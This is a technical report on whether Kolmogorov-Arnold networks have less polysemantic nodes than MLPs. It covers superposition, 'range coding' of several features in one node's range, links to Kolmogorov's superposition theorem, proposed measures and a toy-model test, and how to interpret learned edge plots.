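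However, the 2,304 responses are not 2,304 features, because all six responses to an input are functions of one number and add no information to it. The six-to-one ratio measures how much the layer compresses its responses, but superposition depends on how many features the task requires. The counting argument does not apply if the task needs fewer features than the layer has nodes. This may be true of a physics formula with four variables, but a language model probably needs far more features.

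The pressure on a KAN's nodes may even be greater than in an MLP with the same number of parameters. The layer above has about 885,000 parameters. Ignoring biases, an MLP of that size with 384 inputs, 384 outputs and one hidden layer would have 1,152 hidden units. Each unit can respond to a new combination of inputs. The KAN has twice as many fixed responses, but each depends on a single input, and the KAN combines inputs only at its 384 nodes.

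A test by Ni and colleagues may show the effect of having too few nodes. They assigned random labels to the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that a network could succeed only by memorising the labels. With up to 500,000 parameters, the best MLPs reached 100 percent accuracy, while the best KANs reached 19.4 percent. The KANs had at most 32 nodes in a hidden layer, and the MLPs had up to 512. The shortage of nodes could explain the gap, but so could other differences, such as how well each kind of network trains, and nobody examined what the individual nodes had learned.

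Superposition is possible in a KAN, because the toy model of superposition is itself a KAN. A KAN of shape [5,2,5,5] can store five features in two dimensions. The edges into the two middle nodes, and the edges from those nodes to the five readouts, are straight lines. The last layer then applies one ReLU edge to each readout. Every edge is readable, but the two middle nodes still hold five overlapping features.

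The counting argument covers features stored as directions. A sufficiently curved edge function might also let several features share one node by occupying different parts of the node's range, which would make the node polysemantic even in a layer with more nodes than features.

### How strongly a KAN favours its own nodes

Whatever makes a KAN's nodes a privileged basis, and so gives features a reason to line up with single nodes, has to come from the outgoing edges. To see this, rotate the node values with a matrix R. The new value of node j is

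h′ⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼₖ · hₖ = Σᵢ [ Σₖ Rⱼₖ · φₖᵢ(xᵢ) ]

The expression in brackets depends only on xᵢ, so it is a valid edge function. If the edges leaving each input share a grid, it is also a spline on that grid. A layer can therefore produce any rotated version of its node values as easily as the original, and the incoming edges do not favour monosemantic nodes.

The outgoing edges do tie the next layer to individual nodes. In Actor and colleagues' geometric description, the bends in a KAN layer's output lie on planes perpendicular to the coordinate axes, at the grid points of each node's range. With two nodes and a grid size of 5, eight lines parallel to the axes cut the plane of node values into 25 boxes. In this respect a KAN layer is more closely tied to its input coordinates than a standard MLP layer, whose bends can run in any direction.

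The strength of the preference depends on the shape of the learned curves. The preference disappears if all the outgoing edges are straight, as they are for the two middle nodes in the [5,2,5,5] network. Edges that are nearly straight over the range of values the nodes take create only a weak preference. SiLU is close to x/2 for small values, so the edges of a new KAN with small node values start out nearly straight.

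Some curved edges also leave the basis arbitrary. A KAN of shape [2,2,1] can compute x² + y² with one node holding x, the other holding y, and a parabola on each outgoing edge. It can also use the nodes

(x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2

with the same two parabolas. For x = 3 and y = 1, both versions give 10. In one, each node depends on a single variable, and in the other, both nodes mix the two variables equally. The task and the outgoing curves give training no reason to prefer either version. This symmetry is fragile, since a second output that weights the two squares differently would break it.

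The best experimental evidence on whether KANs prefer particular coordinates comes from Ni and colleagues. They built artificial targets by summing components, each of which applies a nonlinear function, such as squaring, to a weighted sum of s input variables. Each component therefore depends on a single variable only when s is 1. They compared the best KAN with the best MLP at budgets from 250 to 100,000 parameters. The KANs used cubic splines without the SiLU base, and the MLPs could use any of four activations.

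With 16 inputs and squaring as the nonlinear function, KANs clearly outperformed MLPs at moderate budgets when each component involved one variable (s = 1). This advantage shrank sharply when each component involved several variables, and at the tightest budgets MLPs generally did better. At the largest budget, KANs had lower error in every case shown. KANs also did much better with the other three nonlinear functions when s was 1, but the point at which MLPs caught up varied with the function and the budget.

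This is good evidence that KANs learn more easily when each quantity that needs a curve has its own coordinate. Those coordinates were inputs fixed by the experimenters, who measured prediction error, not what the nodes represent. Still, the result suggests that training would favor nodes that hold a single quantity when the next layer has to apply a curve to it, because the curve is then easier to learn.

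Such an incentive may not favour monosemantic nodes. The harder targets apply a curve to a weighted sum of up to 16 unrelated variables. An efficient KAN would use straight edges to form that sum at one node, then square it on an outgoing edge. The node would provide the value the next layer needs, but it would still mix all of those variables. Whether it represents one feature depends on whether the sum counts as a feature, which is the same difficulty that arose with multiplication.

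### Whether training finds the mixed solution

Proponents can reasonably reply that both equivalences show what a KAN can represent, and that training might rarely find the mixed version. No theorem implies that a KAN given "cat" and "car" will add them when it has a free node for each.

There is plenty of evidence that two networks able to compute the same functions can train very differently. Southworth and colleagues find "fundamentally distinct dynamics" in a KAN and its equivalent multichannel MLP. Let A be the matrix that converts between bumps and ReLUs, w the weights in the ReLU version, and η the size of a training step. Ordinary gradient descent on the spline coefficients then has the same effect on w as

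w ← w − η · AᵀA · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Training the ReLU version directly would leave out AᵀA. This matrix amplifies jagged changes to a curve relative to smooth ones. With only ten grid points, the most jagged component receives more than 100 times the weight of the smoothest one for the simplest splines, and about a million times for quadratic ones. When Southworth and colleagues trained networks in stages on finer and finer grids, the KANs became more accurate by orders of magnitude, while the equivalent MLPs gained almost nothing over the coarsest stage.

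Wang and colleagues found a similar difference with a sum of ten waves of increasing frequency. Sufficiently large KANs learned nearly all the frequencies at about the same time in 8,000 training steps. Even deep and wide MLPs still had trouble with the higher frequencies after 80,000 steps.

These findings show that we can't conclude a KAN will be as polysemantic as an MLP just because it is an MLP in another basis. They also give little support to the claim that a KAN will be less polysemantic, because the differences they document are in the shapes of curves. The matrix A consists of separate blocks, one for each edge. It changes how quickly an edge learns smooth or jagged shapes, but it does not connect one edge to another, so it does not directly push two features onto different nodes. It could still have an indirect effect, since fast learning on single edges reduces the need for shared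 units.

Ni and colleagues also report a case where they could identify what training failed to find. They chose a target built from sine waves that an MLP with 64 sine units can represent exactly. With weights set by hand, the network's error was about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Trained from a random start, the same network ended with an error of 0.54, where always predicting the average would give about 1. When the researchers supplied only the correct directions, meaning the combination of inputs each unit should respond to, and trained the rest, the error fell to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The difficulty was finding the right combinations. A KAN's flexible curves do not remove that task when the useful quantities are mixtures of its inputs, because training must still set the incoming edges so that each node adds up the right terms.

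## How a flexible edge could let one node carry several features

Learned edge functions might also make mixing easier. An edge that can bend several times can pick one feature out of a node that holds two, which a single MLP unit often cannot do. This argument rests on a construction rather than on any author's prediction about trained networks. It shows that edge functions can separate features this way, but trained networks may never do so.

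### Two features in one number

Suppose a network tracks two yes/no features, a and b, each equal to 0 or 1. Two straight incoming edges put both into one node:

h = 2a + b

| a | b | h | Edge that reads a | Edge that reads b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each combination of features has its own value of h, so the node loses nothing. One outgoing edge recovers a with a curve through the heights 0, 0, 1, 1, and another recovers b with a curve through 0, 1, 0, 1. Both curves are easy to plot. For b, a single cubic is enough:

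h − h(h − 1) + ⅔ · h(h − 1)(h − 2)

The node is still polysemantic. It stores several features in one number by giving their combinations separate intervals of the number's range, an arrangement this report calls range coding. Rahman and colleagues propose storing several tasks in overlapping ranges, which would be a similar method used deliberately.

Range coding requires neither sparse features nor a shortage of nodes, the two conditions that favour superposition. The toy model's x₁ − x₂ depended on sparsity, whereas 2a + b gives a different value for each of the four combinations of a and b. The counting argument for nodes does not cover range coding in a layer with nodes to spare.

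A single MLP unit cannot read b from h if its activation is monotone, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. ReLU is monotone, so ReLU(w · h + c) can only rise or only fall as h grows, while b has to go up, down and up again. Several units together can do it:

a = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2)

b = ReLU(h) − 2 · ReLU(h − 1) + 2 · ReLU(h − 2)

An MLP can therefore use the same code, but it needs three units in the next layer to decode it, and only the layer after that receives a and b separately. In a KAN, the function on each outgoing edge already has the bends needed to decode a or b.

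### How many features one edge can read

With k yes/no features, the code becomes h = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃ + …, and the node has 2ᵏ levels. To compute any function of those features, an edge must be able to take any value at each level, which requires at least 2ᵏ adjustable coefficients. A cubic spline on five intervals has eight coefficients and can pass through any eight values at evenly spaced levels, so it can compute any function of three features. The hardest single feature to recover is f₁, which alternates between 0 and 1 from one level to the next. With eight levels, the curve must change direction six times, the most this spline allows.

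Each grid-2 edge in Alves and Vicente's small language model has six adjustable parts, which is enough to represent any function of two features but not every function of three.

| Features in the node | Levels | Smallest grid size for a cubic spline | Gap between levels in a range of width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 32 | 29 | 0.032 |
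| 10 | 1,024 | 1,021 | 0.001 |

An edge needs these grid sizes to be able to read every possible function, but some functions need a much smaller grid. The feature with the largest weight is 0 on the lower half of the range and 1 on the upper half, so a curve that rises once can read it, no matter how many other features share the node.

### Sensitivity to noise

The edges that read a node must be steeper when features share it, as the last column of the table shows. If a feature has a node to itself and the node's values span a range of width 1, the edge that reads it can rise from 0 to 1 across the whole range, with a slope of 1. If k features share the node, the edge that reads f₁ must rise from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring levels, with an average slope of 2ᵏ − 1. This magnifies an error in the node's value about 3 times for two features, 7 times for three and 1,023 times for ten. An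 edge can absorb small errors by staying flat around each level, but this takes extra coefficients and makes the rises between levels steeper.

A larger error can corrupt both features at once. Moving from h = 1 to h = 2 changes a from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 0, so an error that pushes the node from 1 to beyond 1.5 is likely to flip both. Other weights would not prevent this, because whenever the sum of a term for a and a term for b has a different value for each of the four combinations, the two middle values belong to combinations that differ in both features.

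Features that come in degrees cause a further problem. The input a = 0.5, b = 0 also gives h = 1, so the outgoing edges would produce the same output as for b without a.

These drawbacks favor other solutions over range coding when the network has spare nodes. The initial edges of a KAN also make range coding harder to learn. They are SiLU-like, with one shallow dip and no other turns, so the curve for b has to develop during training. As it develops, the incoming edges receive conflicting gradients, because increasing h raises the reading of b near h = 0.5 and lowers it near h = 1.5.

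### The same device in Kolmogorov's theorem

A related device is at the heart of the theorem that gave KANs their name, which *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as their conceptual underpinning. In 1900, David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from continuous functions of two. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved him wrong in 1957, and Kolmogorov showed that functions of one variable and addition are enough. For any continuous function f of n variables between 0 and 1,

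f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

where q runs over 2n + 1 values. This is a KAN with one hidden layer of 2n + 1 nodes. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, and only the outer functions Φ depend on it.

For two variables, *A Structured Proof of Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Dzhenzher and Skopenkov, 2021) gives each node a sum of the form φ(x) + √2 · φ(y), which closely resembles 2a + b. The proof cuts the square of possible inputs into many small squares separated by narrow gaps. The function φ is nearly constant along the side of each small square and increases in the gaps, so the node's value stays within a short interval on each small square. The factor √2 keeps these intervals apart. If φ takes a different rational value on each side, no two squares can have the same sum, because √2 is irrational. The outer function then acts as a lookup table, assigning each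 interval the value of f on the matching square.

### Why one sum is not enough

In *Kolmogorov's Solution of Hilbert's 13th Problem*, Bar-Natan begins his outline of the proof with a single sum that can match f as closely as desired on at least 98 percent of the square. The sum fails in the gaps, where φ increases and the node takes values that belong to other squares.

Narrower gaps reduce the failure, but no continuous code can eliminate it. Around any circle inside the square, h rises from its lowest value on that circle to its highest and comes back down, so it takes every value in between at least twice. Different inputs therefore share a value, and a single number that varies continuously with two continuous variables cannot encode both without loss. The code 2a + b avoids this only because its inputs are four separate points with no path between them.

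*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) describes a way to combine inputs into one number using a discontinuous inner function. The construction interleaves the inputs' digits, so that x = 0.27 and y = 0.83 become 0.2873. This number is a function of x plus a function of y (0.207 + 0.0803), so one node could hold it, and a single outer function could compute any function of x and y from it. The discontinuity appears when x reaches 0.2 from below, where its contribution jumps from about 0.109 to 0.2.

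Kolmogorov's proof keeps every function continuous and uses more sums instead. For two variables, it uses five tilings of the square, shifted so that their gaps do not line up. Each of a point's two coordinates falls in a gap of at most one tiling, so every point lies inside a tile in at least three of the five, as *A Guided Proof of the Kolmogorov Arnold Representation Theorem* explains.

If each outer function returns a third of f's value, three covering tilings together give about the right answer. The other two can each add an error of at most a third of f's largest absolute value, so the total error is at most about two thirds of that value, as in Bar-Natan's outline. Repeating the procedure on the remaining error shrinks it by a third each time, so ten rounds bring it below 2 percent of f's largest absolute value.

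With n variables, a point can fall into the gaps of up to n tilings. With 2n + 1 tilings, at least n + 1 cover the point, which is always a majority. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, identifies this majority as essential to building the outer function. Noorizadegan and colleagues credit Sternfeld with proving that fewer than 2n + 1 sums are not enough to represent every continuous function.

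Over most of the input space, each node in this construction encodes the approximate values of all n variables, which makes it about as polysemantic as a node can be.

### The objection that the theorem is irrelevant

Poggio and Girosi (1989) concluded in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* that Kolmogorov's theorem is almost irrelevant to networks that learn. The subtitle of their paper *Representation Properties of Networks* calls the theorem irrelevant.

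Poggio and Girosi argue that a network needs smooth functions to generalise and to withstand noise, while the theorem's inner functions must be highly irregular. They liken these to hashing functions, which scatter data across the addresses of a table. This irregularity is unavoidable. Anatoli Vitushkin measured the simplicity of a class of functions by its smoothness divided by its number of variables, and proved that simpler functions cannot always represent more complex ones. Representing functions of n variables with functions of one variable therefore requires giving up smoothness. Poggio and Girosi add that an implementation with finite precision would be very inaccurate, and that the theorem does not make f any easier to learn because the outer function is at least as complex as f itself.

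Schmidt-Hieber improves the interleaved code by leaving gaps between its values, which lets some of f's smoothness carry over to the outer function. With two inputs, noise that shifts the node's value by about four millionths can still change a decoded input by 1/64.

He also considers keeping only the first K binary digits of each of d inputs, which turns the node into a range code with 2^(Kd) levels. His ReLU network for reading this code has 2^(Kd) + 1 units in its last hidden layer, or 1,025 units for two inputs with five digits each. A cubic spline edge could read any function of those digits without those hidden units, but it would need 1,024 coefficients, so it would not reduce the number of parameters.

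### Smooth approximations and depth

Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that units with a standard S-shaped activation can approximate the one-variable functions as closely as desired. This can take many units. For functions of d inputs that do not change too steeply, Schmidt-Hieber describes a network that reaches an error of order 1/m with dm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ᵈ in the second. With two inputs and m = 10, the layers have 220 and 12,100 units.

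Smooth functions can also keep the small squares apart. In *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025) build an approximate version of the theorem from N sums, using only functions whose slope and curvature change continuously. The weights of the variables scale with successive powers of N, much as a and b have weights 2 and 1. The gaps between neighbouring intervals are 1/N² wide, so a spline with an evenly spaced grid would need on the order of N² grid intervals to follow such a function, or about 100 for N = 10. A coarse grid therefore restricts this kind of coding more than smoothness does.

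Liu and his adviser Max Tegmark reasoned similarly when they designed KANs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*. They thought that smooth functions could approximate the theorem's irregular ones, and that most functions in science are smooth. Liu's first prototypes had two layers, as in the theorem, and performed poorly on scientific tasks, so Tegmark suggested adding more layers.

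With smooth functions and more layers, a network can compute f in stages, and a node can discard information that later stages do not need. For example, a node that computes log x + log y has the same value for the inputs 2 and 6 as for 3 and 4, because the sum depends only on the product xy. A node in Kolmogorov's construction would normally give these two pairs different values.

This reply answers Poggio and Girosi's objection, but it also weakens the theorem as evidence about trained KANs. As Noorizadegan and colleagues note, the architecture doesn't force different regions of the input into separate intervals. Small range codes are still possible because they don't require irregular functions. For example, three yes/no features on a grid of five intervals need only an ordinary smooth spline.

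Freedman agrees that the theorem's exact functions appear impossible to train, but he suspects that training may still produce part of the pattern in its proof. In the two-variable case, three of the five nodes at almost every input do not respond to small changes in that input. He proposes looking for related patterns in trained networks, including KANs. Finding nodes that are flat almost everywhere would not establish range coding, though, because a node that holds a single yes/no feature would also be flat almost everywhere.

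## How polysemanticity can be measured in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network

A trained KAN might separate its features, mix them at its nodes as an MLP does, or pack several into one node's range. Telling these apart requires measuring how mixed each node is. The usual measures come from the toy model of superposition, where the experimenter supplies the features and can check how the network represents each one.

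### Measures built on weight vectors

In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues use the length of a feature's weight vector, ‖Wᵢ‖, to measure how strongly the network represents the feature. The length is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for one the network has dropped. They also calculate what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The denominator grows when other features point along the same direction as Wᵢ.

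Suppose two features share one dimension with weights 1 and −1. Both weights have length 1, so the network represents both features fully. The denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature gets half of the dimension. If the weights are 1 and −0.5 instead, the first feature gets 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the dimension and the second gets 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. In trained toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that the shares cluster at a few fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

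These shares measure superposition, not polysemanticity. In the layer whose two units hold a + b and a − b, each feature gets a full dimension even though both units are polysemantic. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) explicitly uses "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposition". A study of KAN nodes needs to distinguish superposition from polysemanticity because the disputed claim is about individual nodes.

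### What a curved edge changes

The formula for Dᵢ assumes each feature has one fixed direction. In a KAN layer whose inputs are the features, feature i instead adds the vector (φ₁ᵢ(xᵢ), …, φₘᵢ(xᵢ)) to the values of the m nodes. If the edge functions are straight lines through the origin, this vector always points the same way, and the slopes of the lines form an ordinary weight vector. Curved edges make the direction depend on the feature's value. For example, if one edge computes x and another computes x², the vector is 11 degrees from the first node's axis at x = 0.2 and 45 degrees at x = 1.

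Averaging the slopes does not solve the problem. A V-shaped edge function centered at 0 has an average slope of zero between −1 and 1, even though the feature affects the node.

Each feature's share also depends on the scale of the nodes. The toy model's decoder reuses the encoder's weights, which fixes how long the weight vectors should be. A KAN's readout learns its own functions, so a node's values can triple without changing the output if its outgoing curves stretch horizontally by the same factor. But in the layer with a + b and a − b, tripling the first node lowers each feature's share from 1 to 0.61. Rescaling every node to the same variance before measuring removes this dependence. An MLP with a separate decoder needs the same correction.

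### Measures from other architectures

Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the toy-model measures to mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to only some of their subnetworks. They calculated Dᵢ separately within each subnetwork. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) scores the overlap between two features from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (fully aligned). Both approaches still require a direction for each feature.

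Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, work from activations instead. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations and calculate each dictionary item's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Two items with equal shares give F = 2, so in a layer with one neuron the result is two features per neuron, in agreement with Dᵢ = 1/2. In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the true weights.

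The same procedure would work on a KAN's node values, with some limits. The absolute count depends on the SAE's size and settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Interpretable dictionary items also don't prove superposition, since Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can find them without it. The measure can also move in the opposite direction from polysemanticity. Bereska and colleagues cite evidence that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, makes neurons more polysemantic, but in their experiments it reduced the effective number of features by up to half.

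This measure could fail to detect range coding at all. If a node holds 2a + b, one dictionary item can reproduce all four of its values, so F can equal 1 even though the node stores two features.

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) finds feature directions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a known property from the activations. It divides the number of detected features by the number of axes the network effectively uses. In one experiment, networks with 16 channels and only four known features still gave several features nearly the same direction, so having enough channels does not guarantee that features get separate directions.

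Probes would also work on KAN nodes, but they would miss the densest range codes. Pertl and colleagues count a feature only if the probe ranks a random example with the feature above one without it at least 60 percent of the time. Suppose a node stores equally common, independent yes/no features with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. For the feature with weight 1, the probe would score 75 percent if the node holds two features, 62.5 percent if it holds three and about 56 percent if it holds four. With four features, the method would therefore not count that feature, although a sufficiently flexible edge could still recover it perfectly.

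*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a polysemanticity measure for single neurons. The measure splits a neuron's typical examples into two clusters and gives a higher score when the clusters differ more in meaning. It doesn't need weight vectors or a list of features. But if the examples are those with the highest node values, a node holding 2a + b would supply only examples that contain both a and b, so the two clusters would look alike and the score would be low.

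### Proposed measures for nodes and edges

The following three measures are proposals for KANs, and they assume that the experimenter knows the features.

A natural starting point is the share of a node's variance that each feature explains:

sᵢ = Var( E[h | xᵢ] ) / Var(h)

Feature i's share of the variance of a node h is sᵢ = Var(E[h | xᵢ]) / Var(h), where E[h | xᵢ] is the average node value for a given value of feature i. In a first layer with independent features, this share is the variance of one edge's output divided by the variance of the node, and the shares add up to 1. This holds whether the edge functions are straight or curved. The effective number of features per node is 1/Σsᵢ². It is 1 for a node that holds one feature, and 2 for a node that holds x₁ − x₂ when both features vary equally. For 2a + b with equally common features, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective number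 is about 1.5.

Rare features distort this measure. If two features each raise the node by 1, but one is present half the time and the other 1 percent of the time, the common feature accounts for 96 percent of the variance. The features in a comparison should therefore be equally common. Whether a node that detects "a and b together" is polysemantic depends on whether that combination is on the list of features. If a and b are each present half the time, each explains a third of the node's variance, and their combination explains the remaining third.

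Another measure compares how well different kinds of curve recover a feature from one node. Shi and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder recovers a feature accurately enough, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder does. For a single KAN node, it helps to separate curves that only rise or only fall from curves that change direction. The table gives the fraction of a feature's variance that the best curve of each kind recovers.

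| Node value | Feature | Straight line | Curve without turns | Any curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂, yes/no features each present 1% of the time | x₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2a + b, each present 50% of the time | a | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2a + b, each present 50% of the time | b | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A large gap between the last two columns indicates range coding. The opposite pair x₁ − x₂ shows no such gap, because a ReLU is enough to decode it. The test curves should be splines with the same grid size as the network's edges, and they should be scored on data not used to fit them, since a very flexible curve could otherwise fit noise in the sample.

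A feature that can be read from a node is not necessarily one the network uses. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering a feature and showing its causal role as different claims, and the second requires an intervention. For a KAN, the intervention could be to flatten one stretch of a node's range, replacing every outgoing edge function there with a constant, and to record which features the network then gets wrong:

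- If the node holds one feature, only that feature suffers, whichever stretch is flattened.
- If it holds x₁ − x₂, flattening the positive stretch damages x₁ and flattening the negative stretch damages x₂.
- If it holds 2a + b, flattening the stretch that contains 2 and 3 leaves a intact but destroys b whenever a is present. Flattening the stretch that contains 1 and 2 damages both.

The experimenter should override the edge function's output instead of setting a spline coefficient to zero. One coefficient of a cubic spline affects up to four grid intervals, and zeroing it leaves the SiLU base in place.

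The closest precedent is *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which found that a language model neuron often has different typical values for different concepts. The paper compared switching off whole neurons with switching them off only when their values fell within a target concept's range. When GPT-2 classified news articles, both methods reduced accuracy on the target category by 85 to 87 percentage points, but accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.5 points with the whole-neuron method and 6.3 with the range method. The range method was much less selective in a Llama model with three billion parameters, where it reduced accuracy on the other categories by 48 points, compared with 66 for the whole-neuron method.

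These results support intervening on ranges, but they are not evidence of range coding. Each article belonged to only one category, so the experiment could not show whether combinations of features occupy separate intervals.

### A matched toy-model test

No published study appears to have compared KAN and MLP readouts on known sparse features. The closest measurement on an actual KAN is Alves and Vicente's audit of a small language model, which measures how nonlinear and how active each edge is. For toy models, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) derives bounds on the loss for power activation functions, a class that does not include learned splines.

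The closest experiment is a student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, which trained the toy model with six fixed activation functions in the readout. With two features, one hidden dimension and more than 90 percent sparsity, ReLU models almost always stored both features together, while GeLU and SiLU models often used the dimension for only one. Tanh models showed almost no superposition. The shape of the readout function therefore affects superposition, and a KAN can learn that shape. But a model that uses its only dimension for one feature discards the other, so a "monosemantic" model in this experiment may just have represented fewer features.

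A decisive test could use 20 features, all equally important and equally sparse, and two versions of the hidden layer. One would have five nodes, which forces any network that represents all the features to mix them. The other would have 25, enough for every feature to have its own. The edges into the nodes would stay straight in every network, so that Dᵢ remains available alongside the proposed measures. Four readouts would then rebuild the features:

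- an ordinary MLP
- a KAN with curved edges, trained with and without a sparsity penalty
- a KAN limited to straight edges
- an MLP with the same sparsity penalty as the KAN

Both architectures can use the same penalty if it applies to the average size of each connection's contribution. The MLPs also need a nonlinear function on each hidden unit to have a privileged basis. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, would be fairer than a plain ReLU because KAN nodes can also use negative values.

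The straight-edge KAN is a linear network. With five nodes, it cannot match the accuracy of the other networks on sparse features, and its node axes are arbitrary. It is a useful baseline for how mixed the nodes are when nothing aligns features with individual nodes.

To match the KAN's parameter count, the MLP needs a larger readout than the toy model's. With five nodes and a cubic spline on five intervals, the KAN readout has 100 edges with ten parameters each. An MLP readout with one extra layer of 38 units has about the same number of parameters. The test could use grids of 1, 5, 13 and 29 intervals, to allow for range codes of two to five yes/no features. The extra MLP layer would then grow from about 22 units for the smallest grid to 130 for the largest. Running the test with both yes/no and continuous features would show whether any range coding depends on discrete values.

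It is just as important to compare networks with the same loss. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared networks with equal total parameters, the mixture-of-experts models had less superposition, but their reconstruction loss was generally higher, by about 0.03 to 0.08. A KAN with less polysemantic nodes and a higher loss might likewise have dropped the features that were hardest to separate, so the comparison should also check that the networks represent the same number of features.

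Each condition also needs many random starts, because polysemanticity may arise by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reviews an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that this can happen even when a network has enough units for all its features. Bereska and colleagues mention regularization as one possible cause of polysemanticity, so a sparsity penalty might not always reduce it.

The three views predict different results:

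| Measurement | Edge functions reduce mixing | Mixing moves to the sums | Edges allow range coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per node, KAN compared with penalized MLP | Fewer | About the same | More |
| Effect of a finer grid | Fewer features per node, or no change | Little change | More features per node |
| KAN with 25 nodes | Close to one feature per node | As mixed as the MLP | Several features per node, despite spare nodes |
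| Reading a feature from one node | A line or a curve without turns is enough | Often inaccurate with any curve, because features are spread over nodes | Accurate only with a curve that turns |
| Flattening one stretch of a node | Damages one feature | Causes smaller errors in several features | Damages particular combinations of features |

The results with 25 nodes test the first view best, because with five nodes even an ideal KAN would have to mix features or drop some. If the KAN outperformed only the ordinary MLP, that would not be enough to support the view, because the sparsity penalty could have caused the difference.

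The outcome could also change with grid size, because a coarse grid might give cleaner nodes than the MLP, while a fine one might allow range coding. Adding noise to the trained network's nodes would help detect such a change. If a node's values span a range of width 1, an error of 0.05 would not confuse neighbouring levels when the node stores two yes/no features, but could when it stores four. The noise should be added after training, because noise during training can itself make neurons polysemantic.

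## Reading edge plots compared with finding features in activations

The measures in the previous section require the experimenter to know the features, but nobody has a complete list for a network trained on real data. Researchers have to start from what they can inspect, such as the edge functions in a KAN. For an MLP, they usually record the units' activations on real inputs and look for features in those.

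| Step | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Get something to inspect | Plot the edge functions | Record activations on many inputs and train a sparse autoencoder on them |
| Choose where to look | Rank the edges by how active they are | Pick features that are often or strongly active |
| Describe it | Fit a formula to the curve | Label the feature from the inputs that activate it most |
| Test the description | Remove the edge and watch the output | Suppress or add the feature and watch the output |

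The edge functions are part of the trained KAN, so plotting them requires no further training. The dictionary features of an MLP come from a second network, whose training affects what researchers find.

### What an edge plot leaves open

An edge plot shows exactly what the edge computes. If the curve passes through (0.3, 0.7), the edge outputs 0.7 whenever it receives 0.3, regardless of the rest of the input. But beyond the first layer, the plot doesn't show what the 0.3 represents.

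The effect of an edge's output depends on what the other edges add at the node. Suppose an edge raises its node by 0.5, and the next edge squares the node's value. If the other incoming edges add up to 0, the squared value rises from 0 to 0.25. If they add up to −0.5, it falls from 0.25 to 0.

The height of a curve is also partly arbitrary. Adding 3 to one edge function and subtracting 3 from another that feeds the same node leaves the network's output unchanged, but it shifts both plots. It also changes the result of a removal test, because setting the first edge to zero now lowers the node's value by 3 more than before. Replacing the edge's output with its average over the data, instead of zero, avoids this problem.

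Finally, the plot covers the whole grid, while real data may use only part of it. The curve x² looks strongly bent between −1 and 1. But if the real inputs all lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the edge behaves like a straight line with slope 1.4, to within about 0.005. A histogram of the inputs below the curve would show which part of it the data uses.

### Edges in a forecasting model

Mysore (2026) argues in *Temporal Functional Circuits* that plotting learned splines does not explain a forecast, and tries to supply what the plots leave out. The forecasting model adds a KAN correction to a linear prediction. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the correction, and a training penalty pushes the gate toward 0, so the model uses the KAN mainly where the correction reduces the error.

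Even the first-layer edges in this model lack named inputs. For most data sets, the model takes 336 past values, cuts them into 41 overlapping patches of 16, and turns each patch into 32 numbers with a learned linear map. The KAN therefore has 1,312 inputs, each a mixture of 16 consecutive time steps. Each of its 64 first-layer nodes sums 1,312 edge outputs, so that layer has 83,968 edges. This matches one of the two edge counts Mysore gives (about 84,000) but not the other (about 22,000).

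Mysore links an edge to particular lags (past time steps) by multiplying the edge's output by the forecast's sensitivity to that output, then measuring how the product changes with each past value. In one test, on an artificial signal that depends on its own values 3 and 12 steps earlier, the method scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.07 for random guessing and 0.53 for a standard attribution method applied to the whole model. Because the test pooled all the KAN edges, it did not check the lags assigned to any single edge.

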